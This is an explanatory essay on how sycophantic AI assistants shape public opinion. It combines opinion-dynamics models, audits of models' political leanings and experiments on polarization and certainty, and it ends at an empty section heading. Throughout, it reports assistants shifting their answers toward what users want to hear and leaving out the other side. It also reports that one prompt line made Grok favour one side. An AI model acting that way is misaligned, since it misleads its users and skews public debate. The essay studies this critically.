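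Even before chatbots existed, online services had an incentive to exaggerate users' opinions. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018), a news recommender offers only two kinds of article, strongly for and strongly against, and learns which kind a user clicks on. A user who leans slightly one way is mostly sent strong articles on that side. Suppose she starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives her initial view and the articles equal weight. If nine in ten articles favour her side, her opinion settles at around 0.5. More random recommendations make opinions less extreme but reduce clicks. Chatbots can give moderate answers, so they need not exaggerate in this way.

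Disagreement grows without limit when (1 − λ)[(1 − a)μ + ak] reaches 1, which happens in the example when k is about 4.74. Each round of answers then widens the gap more than conversation and initial opinions narrow it. In practice, the ends of the scale stop this growth quite early.

### Disagreement and the average can both move

When k is between μ and 1, assistants pull the average opinion toward ν and also leave the camps further apart than they would be without AI. For example, if k is 0.8 and the assistant's neutral point, ν, is 3, the camps settle at about −0.83 and 1.34, compared with −1.03 and 1.03 without assistants. The camp nearer ν moves toward it by 0.31 points and the other by 0.20, so the gap grows by 5% and the average moves from 0 to 0.26.

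The movement of the average is larger than the assistant's immediate effect. Before anyone has changed their mind, the assistant shifts what the average person hears by 0.12 points. The final shift is about twice that, because people pass the change on to others. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive the same multiplier for their model:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For assistants that answer users, setting m to 1 − a(1 − k) gives a multiplier of 2.1 in this example. The multiplier is larger when people are less stubborn.

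If k is above 1, the average moves away from ν faster than the camps move apart. For the average, μ is 1, since everyone's acquaintances share the overall average exactly. At k = 3, the gap between the camps grows by 23% while the distance between the average and ν grows fifteenfold. The camps therefore stay on either side of ν only if the population starts almost perfectly balanced around it.

Suppose the camps start at −1.9 and 2.1, so their average is only 0.1 above the neutral point of 0. If we ignore the ends of the scale, they settle at about −1 and 4. The left camp moves right, even though its members consult an assistant that exaggerates left-leaning opinions, because they also hear from people on the right, whose assistants exaggerate their views even more. When k is above about 3.14, the average has no resting point. Assistants that exaggerate everyone's opinions can therefore move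 a whole population in one direction.

In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) found a similar sensitivity to balance. They added two opposing media sources to the model, one a fixed percentage above the population's average opinion and one below it. Each time opinions settled, they repositioned the sources relative to the new average and ran the model again. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, two equally strong sources left the average unchanged. But when one source reached just one more person than the other, repeated rounds moved nearly everyone to one extreme.

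### Whether assistants replace other people or the user's own view

So far, people have given weight to the assistant by giving less to conversations with other people. But someone might ask an assistant about a tax proposal instead of recalling what she originally believed and why. She then gives less weight to her initial opinion and listens to other people as much as before.

For a fair comparison, the assistant should have the same total weight in both cases. With λ = 0.3 and a = 0.2, it has 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the weight in each update. If this comes out of the initial opinion, that opinion keeps 16%, other people keep 70%, and the remaining fraction of the gap is

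0.16 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.14k)

With an exact echo, this is 0.36, well below the 0.52 that would remain without assistants. A sycophantic assistant can therefore bring people closer together than no assistant at all, because it echoes the user's current opinion, which conversation has already moderated. The echo replaces the influence of her more extreme initial opinion, so she moves closer to the people she talks to.

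The assistant increases disagreement only if k is above

(1 − (1 − λ)μ) / λ

which is 1.93 here. This is the inverse of 0.52. Since conversation has reduced her opinion to 0.52 of its initial strength, the assistant has to multiply it by 1.93 to pull as hard as the initial opinion did.

An assistant could also take its weight from both other people and the initial opinion, in proportion to the weight each had, as the media sources of Out and colleagues do. Their sources give everyone they reach the same message (k = 0). Extending the calculation to other slopes gives a threshold of exactly 1, so an echo leaves the final gap unchanged and only slows the approach to it.

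| What the assistant replaces | Gap at k = 0 | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | k above which disagreement exceeds the level without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with other people | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Both, in proportion | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1 |
| The user's initial opinion | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.93 |

An assistant with a slope of 0.8 would therefore increase disagreement if it replaced conversation, and reduce it in the other two cases. How people spend the time they save or lose by using assistants matters as much as how agreeable the assistants are. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives some reason to expect that sycophantic assistants replace conversation, since people may avoid conversations that feel effortful. But we cannot infer from this how many conversations people give up, or whether they give up conversations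 with opponents first.

### Differences within a camp

The threshold k > μ also means that one assistant can reduce some disagreements while increasing others. People within a camp also disagree with one another. If they talk to everyone in the camp equally, the views they hear don't depend on which way their own views differ from the rest, so μ is close to 0 for these differences.

An assistant with k = 0.4 that replaces conversation slightly reduces the gap between the camps, from 0.52 to 0.49 of its initial size. But it slightly increases the differences within each camp, from 0.30 to 0.32, because a user's personal deviations from her camp's average get some support from the assistant and none from her acquaintances. An assistant would have to give everyone the same answer (k = 0) to avoid increasing differences within camps, whereas any k below 0.6 reduces the gap between them.

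Disagreement between groups that rarely meet has the highest μ and survives conversation best. Gaitonde and colleagues similarly conclude that propagandists who want to maximize a combined measure of polarization and disagreement between acquaintances do best by planting opposite opinions on the two sides of a division that few relationships cross. Sycophantic assistants are less likely to widen these divisions than any others, because the people on each side already hear so much agreement.

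### When people ignore distant opinions

Under bounded confidence, people disregard any opinion more than ε away from their own. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) reports that a smaller ε produces more echo chambers in such models. An assistant's answer lies |1 − k| × |x − ν| away from the user's opinion, so she listens only if this distance is no more than ε.

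Suppose ε is 3, the neutral point is 0 and a user's opinion is at 8. An assistant that answers 0 to everyone has no effect on her, because 0 is more than 3 away from her opinion. An assistant with k = 0.7 answers 5.6, which is close enough to influence her. If she repeatedly averages the assistant's answer with her own opinion, she moves to 6.8, then to 5.8, and eventually approaches 0. Moderate sycophancy can therefore move people toward the neutral point when an impartial assistant would not influence them at all. In the linear model, by contrast, a lower k always brings the camps closer together.

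Bounded confidence also limits exaggeration. Let ε and k both be 1.5, and let Ann start at −1 and Ben at 1. They are too far apart to listen to each other, so at each step they average their own opinion with the assistant's answer. Ben moves to 1.25, 1.56, 1.95, 2.44 and 3.05. The assistant's next answer is 4.58, which is more than 1.5 away from his opinion, so he stops listening. Ann likewise stops at −3.05. The gap between them has tripled, but it stops growing before they reach the ends of the scale.

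The largest effects may come from small changes to the opinions of people in the middle. If three people start at −4, 0 and 4 with ε = 4, the middle person hears both others and draws them into range of each other, and all three agree on 0 after two steps. If an assistant first moves the middle person to 0.5, she no longer hears the person at −4. She and the person at 4 meet at 2.25, and the person at −4 never moves. The half-point shift therefore produces a split instead of consensus, whereas in the linear model its effect would be no larger than the shift itself.

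### Limits of the linear model

An assistant cannot give an answer beyond the ends of the scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues keep their linear slope below 1 partly to ensure that every answer stays on the scale. A slope above 1 can hold only over part of it. With k = 5 and camps at −2 and +2, the answers immediately reach the ends of the scale, −10 and +10. In the example with a = 0.2, the camps then settle at about −3 and +3, so their disagreement grows by only half, whereas it would grow indefinitely under the formula without these limits. Camps that start more than 3.85 points from the middle end up closer together than they began, however much the assistant exaggerates.

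In a linear model, people also give the same weight to welcome and unwelcome information. Dandekar and colleagues replace this equal weighting with biased assimilation, the tendency to accept supporting evidence readily and examine opposing evidence critically. They express an opinion as a degree of support between 0 and 1. They then multiply the weight of evidence for each side by the person's support for that side raised to a power b. When b is 0, this is ordinary averaging.

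Suppose b is 2 and an assistant tells everyone that the evidence is 60% in favour. By their formula, people whose support starts above 0.4 move to full support, and those who start below it move to full opposition. An assistant with k = 0, which always reduces disagreement in the linear model, would divide the population completely. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites a similar pattern in simulations that used language models in place of people. The networks reached consensus, but fragmented once the researchers induced confirmation bias.

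The model also assumes, for simplicity, that both camps use assistants equally. If only the camp at +2 uses them, and they echo its members' opinions exactly, that camp settles at about 1.19 and the other at −0.99. The average opinion moves from 0 to 0.10, toward the camp that uses AI, because the echoes make its members yield less to their opponents and influence them more. With a neutral assistant that answers 0 to everyone, the average instead moves to −0.11, away from the camp that uses it.

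People also change whom they listen to, so μ can change. In *On an extension of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (Disarò and Valcher, 2023), each person moves toward people with similar opinions and away from people with opposite ones. When two equal camps on either side of 0 discuss a single issue under this rule, conversation no longer moderates anyone on average, and μ is in effect 1. An assistant with a neutral point of 0 and k = 0.8 then reduces the gap between the camps to 0.91 of its initial size, although it would have increased disagreement among people with fixed contacts. An assistant can therefore be more sycophantic without increasing disagreement when the conversations it replaces are more hostile.

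Some results probably hold in more realistic settings. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated their model on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users, replacing the straight line with curves fitted to a language model's actual edits. Individual opinions did not always settle, but the average did, and it moved in the direction of the AI's bias by up to 8.9 times the initial nudge. They did not test assistants that answer users directly, and their simulated users still updated their opinions by weighted averaging.

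*Social Physics* (2026) argues that opinion models are mainly useful for isolating mechanisms, and warns against treating stated opinions as literal physical quantities. People may hide their views, or hold them out of loyalty to a group. The thresholds are therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting the size of a gap. They depend on how an assistant's agreement compares with that of a user's acquaintances, and on what the user would have done if she had not asked the assistant.

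## One model answering everyone: the pull toward a common view

A sycophantic assistant can still have a leaning, and every user encounters that leaning. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with assistants, the leaning is the neutral point ν, and an assistant with a response slope k below 1 draws all its users toward ν. If most people consult a few assistants whose neutral points are close together, those assistants pull the population toward roughly the same view.

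John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued in March 2026 that chatbots would pull users toward a common view. His column, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups chatbots with radio and television, which spread the views of elites and experts, and contrasts them with social media. His evidence was a simulation in which language models played users and discussed politics with the leading chatbots. Half of the simulated users had opinions taken from survey data. He then averaged each user's initial opinion with the chatbot's response, weighting them 80% and 20%. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, but concluded that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes.

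In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch describes the method and objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots. Rosen-Birch also accuses him of ignoring sycophancy.

The weight given to the chatbot's answer affects how far users move, but not in which direction. With a 20% weight, a user's distance from the neutral point is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2k, where k is the answer's distance divided by the user's. Someone 8 points away who gets an answer 4 points away moves to 7.2, and would also move inward if the weight were 5% or 50%. The simulation suggests that k was below 1 for these chatbots and simulated users, but answers can be quite sycophantic and still keep k below 1. It compares users with their own starting opinions, not with what they would have thought after talking to other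 people, so it cannot show whether chatbots leave people closer together than conversation would.

### What assistants tell people on each side

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models and varied only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no personal details, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic than of Republican survey respondents on 70–77% of 500 highly partisan questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On average, the answers moved eight times as far to the right for the conservative Republican as to the left for the progressive Democrat.

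The paper does not report response slopes, but its results on the Political Compass Test, which it scores from −2 (left) to +2 (right), allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that the progressive user's own opinion is at −1.5, that the conservative's is at 1.5, and that the progressive gets the same answers as someone who reveals nothing. The slope, k, is the difference between the two users' answers divided by 3, and the neutral point is the midpoint of those answers divided by 1 − k.

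| Model | Score with no user information | Score for a conservative Republican | Estimated k | Estimated ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | 0.21 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | 0.73 | 0.66 | −0.79 |

All four slopes are below 1, so each model would draw both users toward a point left of the middle. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the users were at −1 and 1, the slopes would be 50% larger, and DeepSeek-R1's answers would match its users' views almost exactly. If progressives also received answers slightly further left, in the average ratio of one to eight, GPT-5's slope would rise to 0.58 and its neutral point would move to −0.94. The direction of the lean is therefore more certain than its size. In the earlier example of two camps, assistants that replaced conversation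 increased disagreement if k was above 0.6, and these estimates are too rough to show whether the models are above or below that value.

The answers to anonymous users may themselves be partly sycophantic. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, they named the Democratic option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. In a separate test, 94% of replies described the anonymous asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. The models may have been adjusting to a left-leaning academic inferred from the format of the questions. This would also help explain why the progressive label changed their answers so little, although answers that already lean left have less room to move further left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT's answers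 without user information were most like those it gave to left-leaning personas.

A developer can apparently change a model's baseline stance without much changing how strongly it responds to a user's views. Fu and colleagues gave five models an ideological persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. The persona changed the models' baseline stance substantially but had little effect on how far a user's opinion or identity then shifted the answers. When a user supplied both an opinion and an identity, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts from each alone.

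### Assistants with the same average

An average score can hide what individual users are told. Suppose one assistant rates the case for legal abortion 5 out of 10 for every user, while another rates it 10 when talking to liberals and 0 when talking to conservatives. Both average 5. A third assistant that refuses to take a position would usually score 5 too, because researchers tend to score refusals at the midpoint.

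*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) separated these cases using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each conversation, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 mirrored users of every leaning, while Google's Gemma 4 took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

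One-sided sycophancy like Grok's can move the average opinion without changing the distance between camps. In the earlier example, the two camps settle at −1.03 and 1.03 without assistants. Suppose a fifth of their outside influence comes from an assistant that exactly echoes the camp on the right and answers 0 to the camp on the left. The camps then settle at about −0.84 and 1.23. The average has moved 0.20 points to the right, but the gap is almost unchanged, so a study that measured only polarization would miss this shift.

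The slope also depends on the topic. All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could adapt to a user's opinion. On climate change and Nazism, five of them gave every user essentially the same firm answer. Those answers, which stated the scientific consensus on climate change and condemned Nazism, lie close to the end of Timoneda's scale. A shared model can therefore make opinions more alike without making them more moderate.

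Its leaning also looks different from country to country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. Across about 148,000 texts, five models usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The test varied the issue and the writing task, from analyses to social media posts, so the results show the models' leanings, not how the models respond to users with different views.

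*AI Pandering* (2026) tested that response in multi-turn conversations. Language models played users who revealed their ideology only indirectly while discussing immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to users of different leanings. These results do not contradict Burn-Murdoch's, because a model can move toward the user and still have a slope below 1. But the accommodation was strongest for the most extreme personas. If the models treat real users the same way, the pull toward the centre is weakest for the people Burn-Murdoch expects it to moderate.

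### How alike different companies' models are

People who use different assistants hear different views only if the assistants differ. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested how similar models are by asking 105 of them questions with many correct answers, such as to name a tree, a tool or a flower. The questions covered 96 categories, and models were usually asked each one eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When told only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

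When models did not give the most popular answer, they mostly gave the same second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. Word frequency does not explain this concentration, because the most popular answer was also the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. In models with public intermediate training stages, the largest shift toward the common answers came when developers fine-tuned them on examples of good replies.

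When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models from five families for statements on contested political topics, the models expressed largely similar opinions. But Timoneda's results show that companies differ in whether their assistants voice an opinion at all, and to whom. Switching assistants may therefore change how much the assistant agrees with the user more than which view it leans toward.

### Small edits to many people's posts

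An assistant's leaning can also reach people who never use it, through text it has edited for others. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics and asked for a new or improved post. They instructed the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored the stance of the original and edited text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

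For most combinations of model and topic, the edits consistently shifted posts in one direction. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it moved them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, part of this shift may be a general tendency to make posts more enthusiastic. The shifts were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly. On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions but shifted posts against it. An audit based only on models' stated opinions could therefore miss the effect of their edits.

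In the opinion dynamics model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the editor turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is its slope. Suppose m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.7 and the population's average initial opinion is 0.4. Editing everyone's initial opinion once moves the average by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06. With stubbornness of 0.3, the average then settles where

x = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (0.8x + 0.2 × 0.7)

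which is about 0.495. The final shift of 0.095 is 1.59 times the initial nudge, as the multiplier given earlier, (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), predicts.

Only people's attachment to their initial opinions limits this growth. Without that attachment, the multiplier would be 5 and the average would end up at 0.7, the editor's neutral point. Lighter editing would then bring the average to the same value more slowly.

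Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an "invisible neighbor" who always holds the opinion ν. In this example, the edits have exactly the same effect as an assistant that gives everyone the same answer and supplies a fifth of each person's outside influence.

In the simulation on part of the Twitter network, the AI edited only some users' posts. On abortion, where 40% of users initially leaned in favour, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side without AI and moved towards "in favour" as the share of users with edited posts increased. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. The highest amplification, 8.9 times the initial nudge, should not be taken as typical, because in the linear model a factor that high requires people to give their initial opinions no more than about a tenth of the weight.

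Platforms can also influence which way an assistant leans. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts, using 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. Of the claims that Grok added to pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the added claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. They traced the difference to one of the four guidelines in X's published prompt, which asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that line, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant. The test shows that one sentence in a prompt can make an assistant favor one side, although the posts dated from 2016 and covered a single subject.

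### Divided and like-minded groups

The linear model assumes that people listen to every view, however distant. Tsirtsis and colleagues summarize *Modeling the impact of large language models on opinion dynamics* (2026), in which Chao Li and colleagues instead assume bounded confidence, meaning that people listen only to views close enough to their own. Li and colleagues added AI systems to the Hegselmann–Krause model as network members whose opinions never change, then ran simulations with artificial data.

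An assistant that never changes its answer can shift the opinion of a whole group. In a small example, three people start with opinions at 2, 4.5 and 7, and at each step they average all opinions within 3 points of their own. Without AI, they agree on 4.5 after two steps. If an assistant that always answers 0 joins them, only the person at 2 is close enough to be influenced by it at first. But she draws the others down, and after six steps all three are within 3 points of the assistant. From then on, everyone moves toward 0.

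Without the person at 4.5, the same assistant increases disagreement. The person at 2 moves to 0, while the person at 7 hears nobody and stays at 7, so the gap between them grows from 5 points to 7. A fixed common source can therefore unite a population if it has people in the middle, but widen the gap if it has none.

Like-minded groups may be especially responsive to an outside view. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the assistants. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person exchanged a rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation with an acquaintance and, in most settings, with an assistant. An assistant instructed to be neutral changed the average final rating by 0.123 points in groups of similar people and by 0.069 points in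 mixed groups.

This agrees with the linear model. If stubbornness is 0.3 and the use share is 0.2, an assistant that gives everyone the same answer reduces the remaining disagreement between camps from 0.81 to 0.60 of its initial size when neighbour similarity is 0.9, but only from 0.52 to 0.45 when similarity is 0.6. Hearing opposing views from an assistant makes less difference to people who already hear them from acquaintances.

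Grisold and Schneider interpret their result as moderation, because similar people otherwise reinforce one another's views. But they measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, which does not by itself show that opinions converged. They also found that information about the user increased an assistant's influence only when the assistant took a side. In mixed groups, an assistant told to disagree changed ratings by 0.123 points without a profile of the user and by 0.211 points with one. All of these changes are small on a five-point scale, and they may differ for real people, who gave more varied answers than models did in Parikh's word test.

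### When the same message drives people apart

A message sent to everyone brings their opinions together only if they move toward it. In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) assume that people who dislike a message move away from it. Their model represents a person's opinions on several topics as an arrow of length 1, with one coordinate for each topic, and represents a message the same way. It measures how well the two agree by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The person then adds the message, multiplied by this agreement, to her opinions and rescales the sum to length 1. If the agreement is negative, she moves away from the message.

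Suppose the two topics are climate policy and electric cars. Ann supports climate policy and Ben opposes it, and neither has a view on electric cars, so their opinions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both hear the message (0.6, 0.8), which recommends electric cars as a way to fight climate change. Ann's agreement with it is 0.6 and Ben's is −0.6, so her opinions become (0.94, 0.33) and his become (−0.94, −0.33). If they keep hearing the message, Ann approaches (0.6, 0.8) and Ben approaches (−0.6, −0.8). Their gap on electric cars grows from 0 toward 1.6, even though they hear the same message.

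In the paper's example, an advertiser ties a new product to one political topic, and 500 people with random initial opinions split after five repetitions. Hązła and colleagues also prove that a long series of random messages divides a population with evenly spread opinions into two equal clusters with opposite views. The messages in the model are advertisements and political campaigns, but the mechanism would apply equally to a chatbot that discusses new subjects in the language of one political side.

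In the model, it is impossible to persuade an opponent directly, and a message has exactly the same effect as its opposite. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge research in which contact with opposing views reduced polarization. So although the model shows that a common message can divide people, it probably exaggerates how easily this happens.

*Opinion Dynamics with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation* (Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2019) models people who move toward opinions they moderately disagree with and away from those they strongly disagree with. Opinions range from −1 to 1. A person with opinion y gives a source with opinion p the weight 1 + βpy, where β measures how entrenched she is. The weight becomes negative if they disagree strongly enough.

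Suppose the source's opinion p is 0.5, β is 4, and each person gives their own opinion a weight of 1. Someone at −0.4 gives the source a weight of 0.2, moves to −0.25 and eventually reaches 0.5. Someone at −0.6 gives it a weight of −0.2, moves to −0.875 and then to −1. The dividing line is at −1/(βp), which is −0.5 here. A source at exactly 0 attracts everyone, and one at 0.1 repels people only if β is at least 10. A shared assistant close to the middle is therefore much less likely to split a population than one with a clear leaning.

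Moderate sycophancy can prevent the split even when the assistant has a clear leaning. In an extension of the example, an assistant with a neutral point of 0.5 and a response slope of 0.6 answers −0.16 to the person at −0.6, which is close enough to attract her. She moves to −0.34 and then to −0.17, and the answers keep moving ahead of her until she reaches the assistant's own position at 0.5. The assistant that stated its own view to everyone drove this same person to the opposite extreme.

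## What experiments find when people consult sycophantic assistants

The models in the earlier sections use an assumed value for how far people follow an assistant that agrees with them. Experimenters measure this by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable assistants, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In others, sycophantic assistants left people with more extreme political attitudes, or more certain that they had been right in a quarrel. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the comparison group, which used no assistant in some cases and talked to one that argued with them in others.

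### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants divided money with a stranger, invested in a fund, estimated a tax bill or forecast the stock market. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Each decision had four steps:

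1. The participant read about the decision and said which way she was leaning, for example toward sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. A random draw gave her no chat, a chat with a standard assistant or a chat with a more sycophantic one.
3. If she had a chat, it lasted between two and a half and four minutes. A ready-made opening message, which she could edit, told the assistant which way she was leaning.
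4. She made her final decision, in most tasks with real money at stake.

The standard assistant, whose instructions were meant to imitate a consumer product such as ChatGPT, was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning.

Even so, chatting with the standard assistant brought participants' decisions closer together. Without a chat, the decisions of participants with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, those who leaned toward the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those who leaned toward the lower option chose 0.10 higher. This narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was significant even at a loose threshold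 (p < 0.10) in only ten. In the only task where the gap widened significantly by that standard, participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks with only two options. In these tasks, someone who leans toward "yes" can only stay there or switch to "no", so anything that makes people waver will narrow the gap, even if it gives them no information. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13. Wavering is unlikely to explain the remaining effect, because the chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

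The more sycophantic assistant had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its arguments were supportive. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower with this assistant than with no chat, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The margin of error allows for a widening of about 0.04 at most. The added sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the convergence that the standard assistant produced.

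Most of the 249 researchers in the accompanying survey had predicted divergence. Although 85% correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic, only 10% expected as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made divergence seem more likely.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to people learning from the assistant while roughly discounting the slant they expect, as in the theoretical model described earlier. Consistent with this account, convergence was greater when the assistant stated more facts and smaller when more of its arguments were supportive. Flattery was the weakest predictor. Convergence was no greater in longer chats, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. These are all correlations, since the experiment did not randomize facts or flattery.

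To find out whether their assistant was typical, they sent the 60 opening messages, one for each task and leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading consumer products of September 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the standard assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. The audit covered only first replies to these 30 tasks, so results could differ for political subjects and long conversations.

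People might still harm themselves by consulting assistants about the wrong things, so before each decision participants said whether they would rather chat with the assistant about that task or a later one. They most wanted help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and were less interested in help with moral ones. They did not favour the tasks in which the assistant produced less convergence.

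Few of the thirty tasks resemble a political argument. In the closest one, participants said how strongly they supported a hypothetical policy, not tied to any party or movement, that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views when their identity is at stake.

### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, chose such subjects. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total, whose designs Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. There were four groups:

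- One talked about gun control with the ordinary model, which had no special instructions.
- One talked to a version with instructions to validate their perspective.
- One talked to a version with instructions to question their beliefs and open them to other views.
- One talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and left out the ordinary model.

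Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that the specially instructed ones shifted attitudes only sometimes. The title therefore describes chatbots told to agree, which are closer to the more sycophantic assistant in the thirty-task experiment than to the standard one.

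Extremity and certainty have different consequences for public opinion. A supporter of gun control who moves from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale has become more extreme. If she stays at 7 but feels surer, an opinion poll records no change, yet her friends may find her harder to persuade. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, she has become more stubborn. In the earlier example of two camps with a neighbour similarity of 0.6, raising stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the part of the initial gap that survives conversation from 0.52 to 0.63. Assistants could thus leave a society more divided by making people surer of their opinions, even if no one's opinion moved during a chat. For this to happen, the added certainty must last until the next conversation with a friend, and an experiment that ends soon after the chat cannot show whether it does.

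Participants in the thirty-task experiment also became more confident that they had made the best decision, even as their decisions moved closer to those of people with the opposite leaning. Whether this confidence is a problem depends on whether it is justified. Batista and Griffiths studied this with 557 people who tried to discover a hidden rule, comparing a default GPT chatbot with feedback designed to confirm or challenge people's guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this experiment as evidence that AI use can heighten confirmation bias.

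Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated the effects of the facts a chatbot presents from those of the validation it offers. One-sided facts accounted for changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with the weak role of flattery in the thirty-task experiment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied whether AI search results favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting and whether their tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect.

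An assistant that is neutral in tone but leaves out one side may therefore change more opinions than one that flatters users but presents both. The omissions that Fu and colleagues counted probably affect public opinion more than compliments do.

Agreement can also have different effects depending on who seems to be agreeing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on an issue of their choice. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then posed as a supporter of one party and agreed or disagreed with them in up to four exchanges. The researchers compared agreement from the participant's own party with the other combinations of party and response.

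None of the combinations measurably changed participants' own positions, but their feelings toward the two parties did change. Before the conversation, they felt 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other. Compared with agreement from their own side, agreement from an opponent reduced this difference by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer toward the other party. Disagreement from their own side reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them colder toward their own. These effects were no longer detectable in a follow-up at least a month later.

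The lack of change in positions is hard to reconcile with the findings of Rathje and colleagues. Participants rated their agreement with GPT-4.1's summary of what they had written, which they could correct first, so many probably started near the top of the scale and had little room to agree more strongly. That would not explain why disagreement did not lower their ratings. The conversations may have been too short or too civil to change anyone's position on an issue they had picked because they cared about it.

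### Personal quarrels

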